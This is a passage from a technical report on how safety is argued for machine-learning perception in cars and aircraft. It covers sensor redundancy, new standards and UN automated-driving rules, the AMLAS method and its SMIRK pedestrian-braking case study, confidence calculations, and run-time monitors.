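p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

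Engineers would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate by testing the complete car as a black box. Knowledge of the design has reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of about 100.

Almost all of the saving depends on the radar and the lidar missing objects independently. Suppose some condition makes both miss the same object in one encounter in 5,000. From this cause alone, the car then fails about 18 times as often as the calculation predicts, and a test with 1,000 encounters has only an 18% chance of including even one such case. Werling and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a real example. Radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background, so both are more likely to miss it. Rain can also shorten the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthen the distance it needs to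 stop.

In their full method, engineers therefore do more than multiply failure rates. They look for conditions that affect several parts, measure each sensor separately in each type of hazardous scenario, and simulate the combined effects. They use separate failure rates for stationary obstacles and moving traffic. This is a substantial improvement, but it still depends on engineers identifying the shared causes. The method suits a system that drives only in traffic jams better than one that has to drive everywhere.

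Experience with conventional software gives little reason to assume that failures are independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independent failures would explain. Deep networks can also fail together because developers may train them on the same images, labeled by the same people. Separate datasets and different kinds of sensor reduce shared failures, but neither a camera nor a lidar can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

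Butler and Finelli explain why testing cannot easily supply the missing evidence. If a system fails when any two of its three parts fail, each pair must fail together less often than the whole system is allowed to fail. Checking this directly is as hard as testing the whole system. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reaches a similar result for self-driving cars. Independent subsystems greatly reduce the data that engineers need, while correlated ones reduce it less, and engineers need additional data to show that the correlation is low enough. In the BMW example, 1,000 encounters are enough if the sensors are independent. Engineers would need about 270,000 encounters to show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a given pair of sensors misses the same pedestrian less than 0.000011 of the time.

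## Have new standards and regulations for machine learning closed the gap?

Since 2020, standards committees and regulators have written several documents for machine learning and automated driving. Some list measures for developers to consider, and others set objectives in the style of DO-178C. The most important new rules for cars require a safety case.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a bug, while ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when every part works as intended. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For a known hazardous situation, such as fog, developers can improve the design or exclude fog from the operating domain. They must search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.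 The standard organises this search but provides no way to determine how many hazardous situations remain undiscovered.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics the case must address and common mistakes to avoid, but it does not prescribe a test or a passing score. A developer can therefore conform to it with many kinds of evidence, provided the argument is sound.

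ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is the most direct attempt to fill the gap that ISO 26262 left. It sets out a life cycle for the AI parts of a vehicle, from safety requirements and data to testing and monitoring in use, and calls for an assurance argument that combines the results. It recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (making extra training examples by altering existing ones). ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating the automated driving system as a whole. Neither is a full international standard. ISO publishes such specifications when a field needs guidance before its experts are ready to agree on a standard.

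Pavlitska and colleagues checked whether such documents address five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to new conditions, heavy demand for computing power, opacity, implausible outputs such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, and lack of robustness. In their comparison, only UL 4600 touches on all five, while ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning. They conclude that the standards together do not fully cover these weaknesses. The comparison is brief and serves to introduce their own method, so it is weak evidence of each standard's quality.

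In their worked example, they applied the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 to a network that generalises poorly, and derived the safety goal that the system must reliably detect and classify objects in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". The goal is sensible but restates the problem, because the developer still needs to argue that performance in the tested scenarios will carry over to unseen ones.

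### The aviation committees' account of the gap

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society that writes standards for aircraft and cars, formed a joint committee on AI in aviation. The committee first checked whether existing aerospace standards suited the way developers build machine learning. SAE published the result as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), subtitled "Statement of Concerns". Four years later the committee summarised the gap in a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025):

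| What the current approach relies on | What machine learning changes |
|---|---|
| Engineers work from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models. | Engineers work from data. |
| People design the software and hardware so that other people can understand and audit them. | People cannot directly understand the complex design of a model. |
| Source code traces to functional requirements. | A machine develops the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs. |

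Academic critics had made the same points, but this list comes from people who work with the existing standards. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page names chairs from Airbus and Thales. The committee includes manufacturers and aviation authorities. Its members would have had good reason to keep using DO-178C unchanged if they had thought it would work.

### ED-324, the aviation standard in preparation

The committee's standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and it covers equipment on aircraft and on the ground. Its central concept is the "machine learning constituent", a unit made up of one or more models and the data processing they need. For a system that recognises runways, the constituent might include the network and the code that prepares each camera image, while the cockpit display would remain ordinary software. Developers would meet new objectives for the constituent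 and follow the existing standards for the rest of the system.

Like DO-178C, ED-324 sets objectives that depend on how severe a failure would be. The requirements for performance, data quality and process come from the system level. The 2025 presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". In practice, engineers would decide how often the runway detector may be wrong, then show that it stays within that limit. This replaces the missing trace from requirements to weights with a measurable target for the whole network. Engineers still have to justify the target and show that their test data represent real flight conditions.

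The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It does not cover information security or human factors. Most importantly, developers cannot use it for anything above Level C, the level for failures with major effects, which excludes any network whose failure could destroy an aircraft or kill some of the people on board.

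The committee says the cap guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. The cap also keeps machine learning within a range where testing can provide useful direct evidence. FAA guidance associates major effects with a probability of no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence, and 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach that total in 300 days. Supporting the one-in-a-billion figure for catastrophic failures would take the same fleet more than 8,000 years. Software levels do not translate directly into failure rates, but the comparison shows how much easier the committee has made its task by leaving out Levels A and B.

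Work on ED-324 has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Separate reports on human factors and security have the same target. The supporting information, the worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) are due in June 2027. If the standard is published on time, its first users will have to work without the committee's examples for six months.

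EASA, the European regulator, has been developing its own guidance in parallel. The second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* runs to 283 pages. The levels describe how much the machine does, not how serious a failure would be. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. In November 2025 EASA began to turn this guidance into formal rules by publishing a first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI.

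### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators of cars have taken a different approach. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They apply to systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) set out the main duties of manufacturers in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*:

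- Run a safety management system, the company's procedures for managing safety from development to the end of the vehicle's life, and submit it to audits.
- Validate the driving system through simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.
- Submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- Monitor the vehicles in service, report critical events promptly, and send the authorities safety data every year.

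The rules also assume that the software will not change how it drives by learning inside the vehicle. ED-324 has the same restriction, which makes sense because a car that kept learning would gradually become a different system from the one in its safety case. Manufacturers can still retrain a network outside the vehicle and send the new version to every car.

At a UN session in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (session record on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This is a change from the earlier UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which includes a standardised set of scenarios that a vehicle must pass. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*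 (2025) compares these scenarios to a driving test.

The new rules contain general requirements for driving, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, points out that the rules set no quantitative performance requirements and call for no particular technology. The manufacturer has to describe the operating domain, including its roads, weather, lighting and other traffic, and argue that the vehicle is safe there.

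Manufacturers will probably rely on simulation for much of that argument, because they cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before approval. The rules therefore require evidence that the simulation is credible. Authorities may also ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests, so the manufacturer does not fully control which evidence they see.

### How safe is a careful driver?

The overall benchmark requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". No accident statistic measures this directly. National crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car that only matched the average would not meet the benchmark. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the benchmark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal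 recognises different approaches, including comparison with a reference driver.

The choice of reference driver can decide whether a car passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 26 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops after about 24 metres. A driver who takes a full second to react needs almost 28 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. An automated car that also hits the pedestrian at 17 km/h has done as well as the second driver but worse than the first. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person, so an assessor has to judge the manufacturer's reasons for choosing one.

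Even the rules' definitions require the kind of judgement that makes "pedestrian" hard to specify. In May 2026 the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They left the question for a later meeting.

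### Who assesses the case, and when?

Whether new regulations have closed the gap depends on which of two parallel instruments a country uses. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for countries outside that system, such as the United States, Canada and China. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, a type approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may review it under Regulation No. 26, depending on the country.

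| Place | What the UN rules change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, South Korea and other type-approval countries | An authority reviews the safety case before sale, once the country applies Regulation No. 185 | In force around 30 January 2027 at the earliest |
| China | A mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, develops the draft global rules in more detail | New vehicle types from 1 July 2027, all types from 1 July 2028 |
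| Canada | Nothing until the government changes its own safety standards | Broader implementation expected to begin in 2027 |
| United States | Nothing binding, though the regulator is updating its voluntary guidance | Comments on the guidance until 31 July 2027 |

In its treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will fail if more than one-fifth of them do so. This timetable does not fit UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month.

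Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without a second assessment. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of authorities also applied to those that only receive an approval. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority that grants it, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Mutual recognition avoids repeated work, but only one authority may ever examine the safety case, and an assessor as careless as the Nimrod's independent adviser could then admit a car to many countries.

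In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations, because a duty to make a convincing argument is not specific or objective. The regulator, NHTSA, may still include a chapter on safety cases in its new guidance, but manufacturers would not have to follow it.

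### Problems that the first version left open

UN groups started revising the rules within months. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that compares the requirements in Regulation No. 185 with its provisions for assessing them. The paper identifies requirements with no specific assessment, assessments with no corresponding requirement, and some that do not match directly. It also raises the question of whether to remove the section on assessment. Authorities can presumably work around such mismatches, but they may do so in different ways.

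In October Japan raised the problem of end-to-end driving systems. It said that they can respond more flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps, but that there is limited visibility into their decisions, their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is difficult to find. It proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules. The rules therefore already apply to end-to-end systems, but regulators have yet to work out what special requirements, if any, these systems need.

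The Netherlands proposed adding an "AI management system" that would cover data, model development, testing and changes to a model. It would regulate how the company works instead of setting technical requirements for the product, and would avoid a new approval for each update. This would solve the problem that developers retrain networks far more often than authorities can reassess a vehicle. However, it would have the same weakness as other process-based standards. A well-run company can follow its procedures and still release a network that is worse at detecting cyclists, and the authority might learn of this only from the monitoring data.

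Another British paper concerns car makers that buy a driving system from a supplier. Authorities could approve the system separately, as they do for tyres and lights, and avoid repeating the same assessment for every model of car. But the supplier might withhold information from the car maker, and legal responsibility could become unclear. According to the paper, splitting the requirements between the two companies is also likely to be difficult. A safety case for the whole vehicle depends on both companies, since the same software may perform differently if the cameras are mounted higher or the brakes are weaker.

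GlobalAutoRegs also lists a guidance document, dated 13 November 2026, that covers the structure of the safety case. It is intended to make manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. This should reduce differences between assessors, but there is no record of approvals yet to show whether it does.

### Monitoring after approval

In-service monitoring is the UN rules' biggest departure from the older idea of approving a finished product. According to Sandhu and colleagues, manufacturers must report events including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and driving outside the operating domain, and submit any required follow-up reports within 30 days. The cars must record safety data, and it must be possible to disable their driving systems remotely until someone authorises them again.

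Under such rules, an event like the one in which several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure could be reportable even if nobody was hurt. It would clearly be reportable if the manufacturer had excluded such closures from the operating domain. If the manufacturer had included them, the event might not fit any category on the list, even though it would be good evidence against the claim that the car could handle them.

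The European Commission has examined whether authorities could use warning signs that appear before accidents. Its researchers tested several measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from human driving. Given one crash and one period of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Time to collision, the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed, would do so 83.2% of the time.

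These measures could reveal that a fleet has started to follow other cars too closely after an update. Like extrapolation from hard braking, they are less suited to revealing missed detections. If the monitoring software measures distances with the same network that failed to detect a road user, it will also miss any near-miss with that road user. The results come from human drivers, so someone would have to repeat the test on automated cars before relying on the scores.

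### European laws that depend on unfinished standards

The EU also regulates AI in products through general laws, and these depend much more on standards than the UN rules do. The AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but leaves the definition of "appropriate" to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows one of these standards can presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements of the law. Until the standards exist, a manufacturer has to work out for itself what level is appropriate.

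The AI Act's duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were late. The Machinery Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2023 with a start date of January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own regulators.

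A joint committee of two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is working on the standards for the AI Act. International committees are also working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which would set requirements and validation methods for AI in safety functions across industries. It was still a draft in 2025, when the National Academies expected it to be the basis for later changes to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. Its predecessor, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is a technical report that identifies important properties and challenges but imposes no requirements.

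The delays show a practical advantage of safety cases. A regulator that requires an argument can start regulating before experts agree on the right techniques, whereas a law that depends on a detailed standard has to wait until they do. But the regulator then needs assessors who can judge each argument without a detailed standard to rely on.

### Are the standards catching up?

One could see all this as standards adapting to a new technology in the usual way, as DO-178C eventually accommodated newer programming methods. The new documents cover training data, generalisation and retraining, which the older standards did not cover. ED-324 will give aircraft manufacturers objectives they can plan for. Car manufacturers in type-approval countries will have to monitor their cars and report failures, which is a substantial gain whether or not anyone can explain the neural network.

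Another reading is that the committees have left the hardest questions to others. No document provides a substitute for a complete specification of a pedestrian, traceability to individual weights, or a coverage measure for deciding when to stop testing. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer argues that its evidence is enough, and an authority decides whether to accept it. ED-324 keeps fixed objectives only by excluding the software whose failure would be most serious.

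The second reading fits the technical problems better. As Adler and Klaes argued, the committees have no sound basis for a list of compulsory techniques, so this is not necessarily a failure on their part. But they have not shown that an assessor can answer the questions they could not answer themselves.

In 2025, a National Academies committee similarly found that governments had made meaningful progress on guidance for AI, but that these measures alone could not meet the stringent requirements of safety-critical systems. It called for new standards, regulations and testing methods. The UN has since produced a regulation, whose monitoring duties partly meet the committee's demand that companies learn from incidents in service. The testing methods are still missing. The committee wanted test sites and "digital twins", simulations that closely reproduce both the vehicle and its surroundings.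 For example, a simulated radar should show the same false objects from reflections as the real one. Showing that a simulation is this accurate is itself a research problem, which the UN's credibility requirements leave to each manufacturer.

The committee also proposed a publicly funded, independent body that would collect reports of crashes and near misses and publish regular safety results. A technical panel would keep changing the test scenarios, partly at random and partly in response to recent failures, so that developers could not design a system to pass a known test. These tests would bring back some of the pass/fail testing that the UN rules play down, but they would check the safety case rather than replace it. For instance, an assessor who doubted a manufacturer's claim about construction closures could check how the car had performed in closures the manufacturer did not choose.

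## What does a safety case for a deep learning component contain?

The new rules for cars leave each manufacturer to decide how to argue that its neural networks are safe. One detailed public method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Its six stages follow the usual steps of building a network. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version. For each stage, it provides an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation, which developers fill in as they gather evidence.

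| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment | Descriptions of the system, the component and the operating domain |
| Requirements | Measurable targets for the network capture those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| Data | The data are good enough to train and test the network | Checks on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
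| Training | The developers chose and trained the network suitably | A log of design decisions, and results on internal test data |
| Verification | The network meets its targets on data that its developers never used | Independent tests, and mathematical proofs where possible |
| Deployment | The requirements still hold in the finished system and throughout its use | Integration tests and monitoring |

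Developers often have to return to an earlier stage. If tests show that fog causes errors, for example, they may need a new requirement about fog and more images taken in fog.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues from Swedish companies and research institutes applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency. They believe nobody outside York had completed AMLAS before. They published the code, 185 GB of labelled images, the test records and the whole safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

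SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar detects an object and works out when the car would hit it if neither changed speed or direction.
2. If the answer is less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
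4. A few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK applies the brakes fully.

### Scoping and requirements

SMIRK's developers kept the operating domain as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane country roads, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves at less than 15 km/h. The case excludes people sitting or lying on the road and deliberate attacks on the camera.

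The developers identified two hazards at a workshop. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They judged a missed pedestrian more severe, but noted that the driver can still brake, whereas a driver cannot counteract ghost braking. This reasoning affects the whole case because it gives the developers grounds to tolerate some missed pedestrians. It is also the weakest part of the scoping stage, since AMLAS takes the hazard analysis of the wider system as an assumption. If drivers come to rely on SMIRK and watch the road less closely, the assumption fails, and no test of the network would reveal it.

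In the requirements stage, the developers turned "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" into targets for the network. For example, it must detect pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. Engineers from the partner organisations then inspected the draft and found a gap, so the developers added requirements that the network detect pedestrians whatever their size or appearance.

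The weakest part of the SMIRK safety case is its choice of numerical targets. Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK worked with it in simulation. This shows that the target is achievable, but not that a system that misses 7% of pedestrians is safe enough. More generally, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how measures of a network's performance relate to safety requirements, or how to select suitable targets.

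Paterson and colleagues use a network that detects stop signs to illustrate the difficulty. Their safety requirements are that the network detects a sign in 95% of images within 80 metres, reports a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images, and places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They then set a single target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed ones, so a network could make up for missing more signs by placing the others more accurately. The developer therefore has to show that a network scoring 0.90 would satisfy all three requirements.

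### Data and training

Under AMLAS, the data should resemble what the component will meet in use, cover the important variations, have correct labels, and include enough examples of each kind. In the stop-sign example, the developers list six factors, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, with three or four values each, giving up to 1,728 combinations. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove the irrelevant signs. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the developers add artificial ones.

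SMIRK's developers avoided most of these problems by generating every image in the simulator. Eight human figures each followed the same 616 paths, at various speeds, angles and distances, and the simulator supplied exact labels. But the simulator shows only what a script puts there, and the only non-pedestrians in SMIRK's images are five plain shapes, such as cones and cylinders. The images therefore lack the bushes, postboxes and shadows of a real roadside, which a network could mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues regard this as a serious limit, and say that nobody yet knows how to specify which non-pedestrians simulated data should include.

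The training data contained three of the eight figures: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a businessman. Internal tests used two others, and verification used the last three. This split makes the later tests more demanding, but the network learned to recognise pedestrians from three adult figures.

The safety argument for the training stage relies on a record of the developers' decisions. Its main weakness is that they make those decisions using data they already have. For example, the developers set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian at 0.448, on a scale from 0 to 1, to keep false detections on their validation images within the limit of 0.1% per image. The only non-human object in those images was a cylinder. The internal tests introduced cones and spheres, which raised the rate to 0.42%, more than four times the limit.

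### Verification

Engineers from a company that did not build the network ran the verification tests on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker and two new shapes.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
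| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone makes too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the anomaly detector, which rejected every plain shape. Some detections counted as false are harmless, because the test counts an error if the network's box overlaps too little with the correct one, even when the box contains a pedestrian and braking would be right.

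Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, and they published everything, so a reader can check this. The written requirement for sequences allows at most 1% of them to have more than one miss, but the table of results uses a limit of 3%. The measured figure is 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The other problem is that SMIRK misses the construction worker too often. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and about 92% of the additional misses were images of him. He appears in roughly 30,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of them, above the 7% limit. This is probably because his work clothes look unlike anything the three training figures wore. SMIRK passes on average but fails for one of the three people in the test, despite the requirement that appearance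 should make no difference. Borg and colleagues examined the results for children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found them within the limits.

The number of images also overstates the evidence. The three figures walked only 1,848 paths between them, and misses came in clusters. If misses had been independent, about 0.34% of the sequences would have contained two or more, but the actual share was nearly seven times that. This stage's greatest weakness is that the verification data come from the same simulator and paths as the training data, so they can show that the network fails on a new figure but not that it fails on a real road.

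### Deployment, and the doubts on record

Finally, the developers tested the complete system in simulated drives. Combining the pedestrian's position, distance, appearance, speed and direction with the car's speed gave 2,430 possible scenarios. The developers chose 25 that included every pair of values at least once, added 13 with plain shapes, and repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h from 20 metres away, and braking made almost no difference. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape.

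The construction worker appears in only four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time. Four successes are quite likely even if the system misses him in 8% of images, so a weakness that shows up in the larger set of images could easily go undetected in these tests. The small number of scenarios is the main weakness of SMIRK's deployment stage, and a real product would have others. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the network with less precise weights, so engineers have to repeat the verification tests on that computer.

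AMLAS requires developers to keep a log of known errors. According to SMIRK's log, the network often misses pedestrians who are partly outside the picture, and has trouble detecting distant children because they occupy so few pixels. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians at the edge of the image. Borg and colleagues also doubt the realism of the simulated radar, which gave the same signal for every pedestrian and one simple signal for all the shapes. The industrial partners were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might imply liability, so as a compromise the published case largely conceals which partner did what. Borg and colleagues accept that this makes their work less trustworthy.

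### What 40,000 tests are worth

SMIRK's results are plain percentages, and doubts about the data appear separately, in prose. In the 2026 paper that also contains the calculation of 11.6 million km, Burton and colleagues show how such doubts can change the number itself. Their network has to be right at least 98% of the time. It passes 39,800 of 40,000 randomly chosen tests, or 99.5%. The standard error is

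√(0.995 × 0.005 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 0.035 percentage points

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 99.43% to 99.57%, well above the target.

This interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tests. It is valid only if every label is right and the tests resemble the conditions of use. Reviewers who checked 1,000 labels found three errors. At that rate, about 120 of the 40,000 tests have a wrong label. That is a lot compared with the 200 recorded failures, because a wrong label can hide a failure or create a false one. The only assurance that the data are representative comes from the company that supplied them.

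The adjustment uses subjective logic, a form of probability that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, explain how to turn r successes and s failures into three quantities that add up to 1:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 1,000 labels give a belief of 997 ÷ 1,002, or 99.5%, that a label can be trusted. To allow for unreliable labels, the assessor multiplies both the belief and the disbelief from the tests by 99.5% and counts the remainder as uncertainty. The assessor then does the same for the doubt about representativeness. The final estimate is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

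| Evidence taken into account | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40,000 tests | 99.495% | 0.500% | 0.005% | 99.50% |
| Also the errors in the labels | 99.00% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 99.25% |
| Also the supplier's assurance | 98.01% | 0.49% | 1.50% | 98.76% |

The last row assumes 99% belief that the data are representative, which reproduces the published estimate of 98.76%. With these inputs, the 95% range runs from about 96.3% to 99.9%, so the estimate is above the target but the lower bound is below it. The uncertainty is 1.5%, the same as about 131 tests would leave (2 ÷ 133 ≈ 0.015). The two doubts have in effect reduced 40,000 tests to 131, too few to rule out a success rate below 98%. The label errors alone would have left the lower bound at about 98.2%, so the network misses the target because of the supplier's unsupported assurance.

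More tests from the same data would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from doubts about the data. Even with four million tests, it would stay close to 1.5%. The developer would do better to compare the data with recordings from real roads. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

The estimate itself deserves less trust. The assessor chose the 99% without measuring it, and choosing 95% would have given an estimate of 96.8%. Splitting the uncertainty evenly between success and failure is also only a convention. Graydon and Holloway object to other confidence calculations because nobody has a trustworthy source for the inputs, and their objection applies here too. But the plain interval also depends on a judgement, that the data are perfect. In Herd and Burton's experiments, single-number estimates of a network's performance tended to be too optimistic.

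### Run-time monitors

"Machine learning systems tend to fail when they encounter novelty," the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich explains in Lab Manager. One response is to add a monitor that detects the network's failures while the system is running. The safety case then has less to prove about the network, but it must also show that the monitor detects enough of the failures in time and that the system can then respond safely.

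Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake in one encounter in 1,000, and a monitor catches 99% of the mistakes. If the safe action it triggers always works, a dangerous mistake gets through in one encounter in 100,000. A simple monitor may also be easier to verify than the network.

With tests alone, evaluating the monitor takes about as many encounters as testing the complete system directly. By the rule of three, the monitor must catch all of about 300 network failures to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99%. A network that fails once in 1,000 encounters would take about 300,000 encounters to produce that many failures. Engineers would need the same number to show directly that the complete system fails at most once in 100,000 encounters. Evaluating the monitor separately saves effort only if they can produce realistic failures faster, for instance in simulation, or prove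 something about the monitor without testing it. If the monitor also raises false alarms in 1% of ordinary encounters, it will trigger about ten unnecessary reactions for every real network mistake.

SMIRK's anomaly detector shows how such a monitor can fail. It compresses the part of the image containing the supposed pedestrian by about 97%, rebuilds it, and compares the result with the original. It learned to do this with the training images, so a large difference suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But a detection in an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily wrong, as the construction worker's results suggest. Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly permanently, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking altogether. Within 10 metres the detector could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person, and the developers switched it off at that range.

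When the detector rejects a pedestrian that the network has found, SMIRK leaves the driver in control. That is reasonable for a system that assists a driver, but a driverless car would need a different safe action. It might slow down or stop, but stopping suddenly on a fast road is itself a hazard. SMIRK's detector also protects only against ghost braking. It examines only images in which the network found a pedestrian, so it cannot catch a missed pedestrian, and it can cause more misses by rejecting real ones.

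AMLAS focuses on the network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at Adelard, wrote a broader set of argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl. The templates cover the requirements and hazards of an autonomous system, a sensor that uses machine learning, a safety monitor, and changes to the system over time. The monitor template has separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. In a car, these might respond to fog, a failed camera and an abrupt swerve.

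Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding rather than forms to simply fill in. They attach possible defeaters to the claims and expect the argument to grow as its writers deal with them. They tried this out at two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for objections. One technique they suggest is writing a counter-case, arguing that the claim is false.

Monitoring also has to continue after deployment, because the hazard analysis may be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Once it was in use, people noticed that it could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not listed this hazard, and a monitor that checked only the diagnosis would have counted these cases as successes.

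### Waymo's method

Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) describes how the company builds its safety case. The overall claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's design, in how it drives, and in its operation as a service, such as what happens when a car stops and needs help. The company records counter-arguments beside its claims so that reviewers see both. For example, beside a claim that the cars can handle freeway construction, it might record that crews sometimes lay out closures in ways the cars have never encountered.

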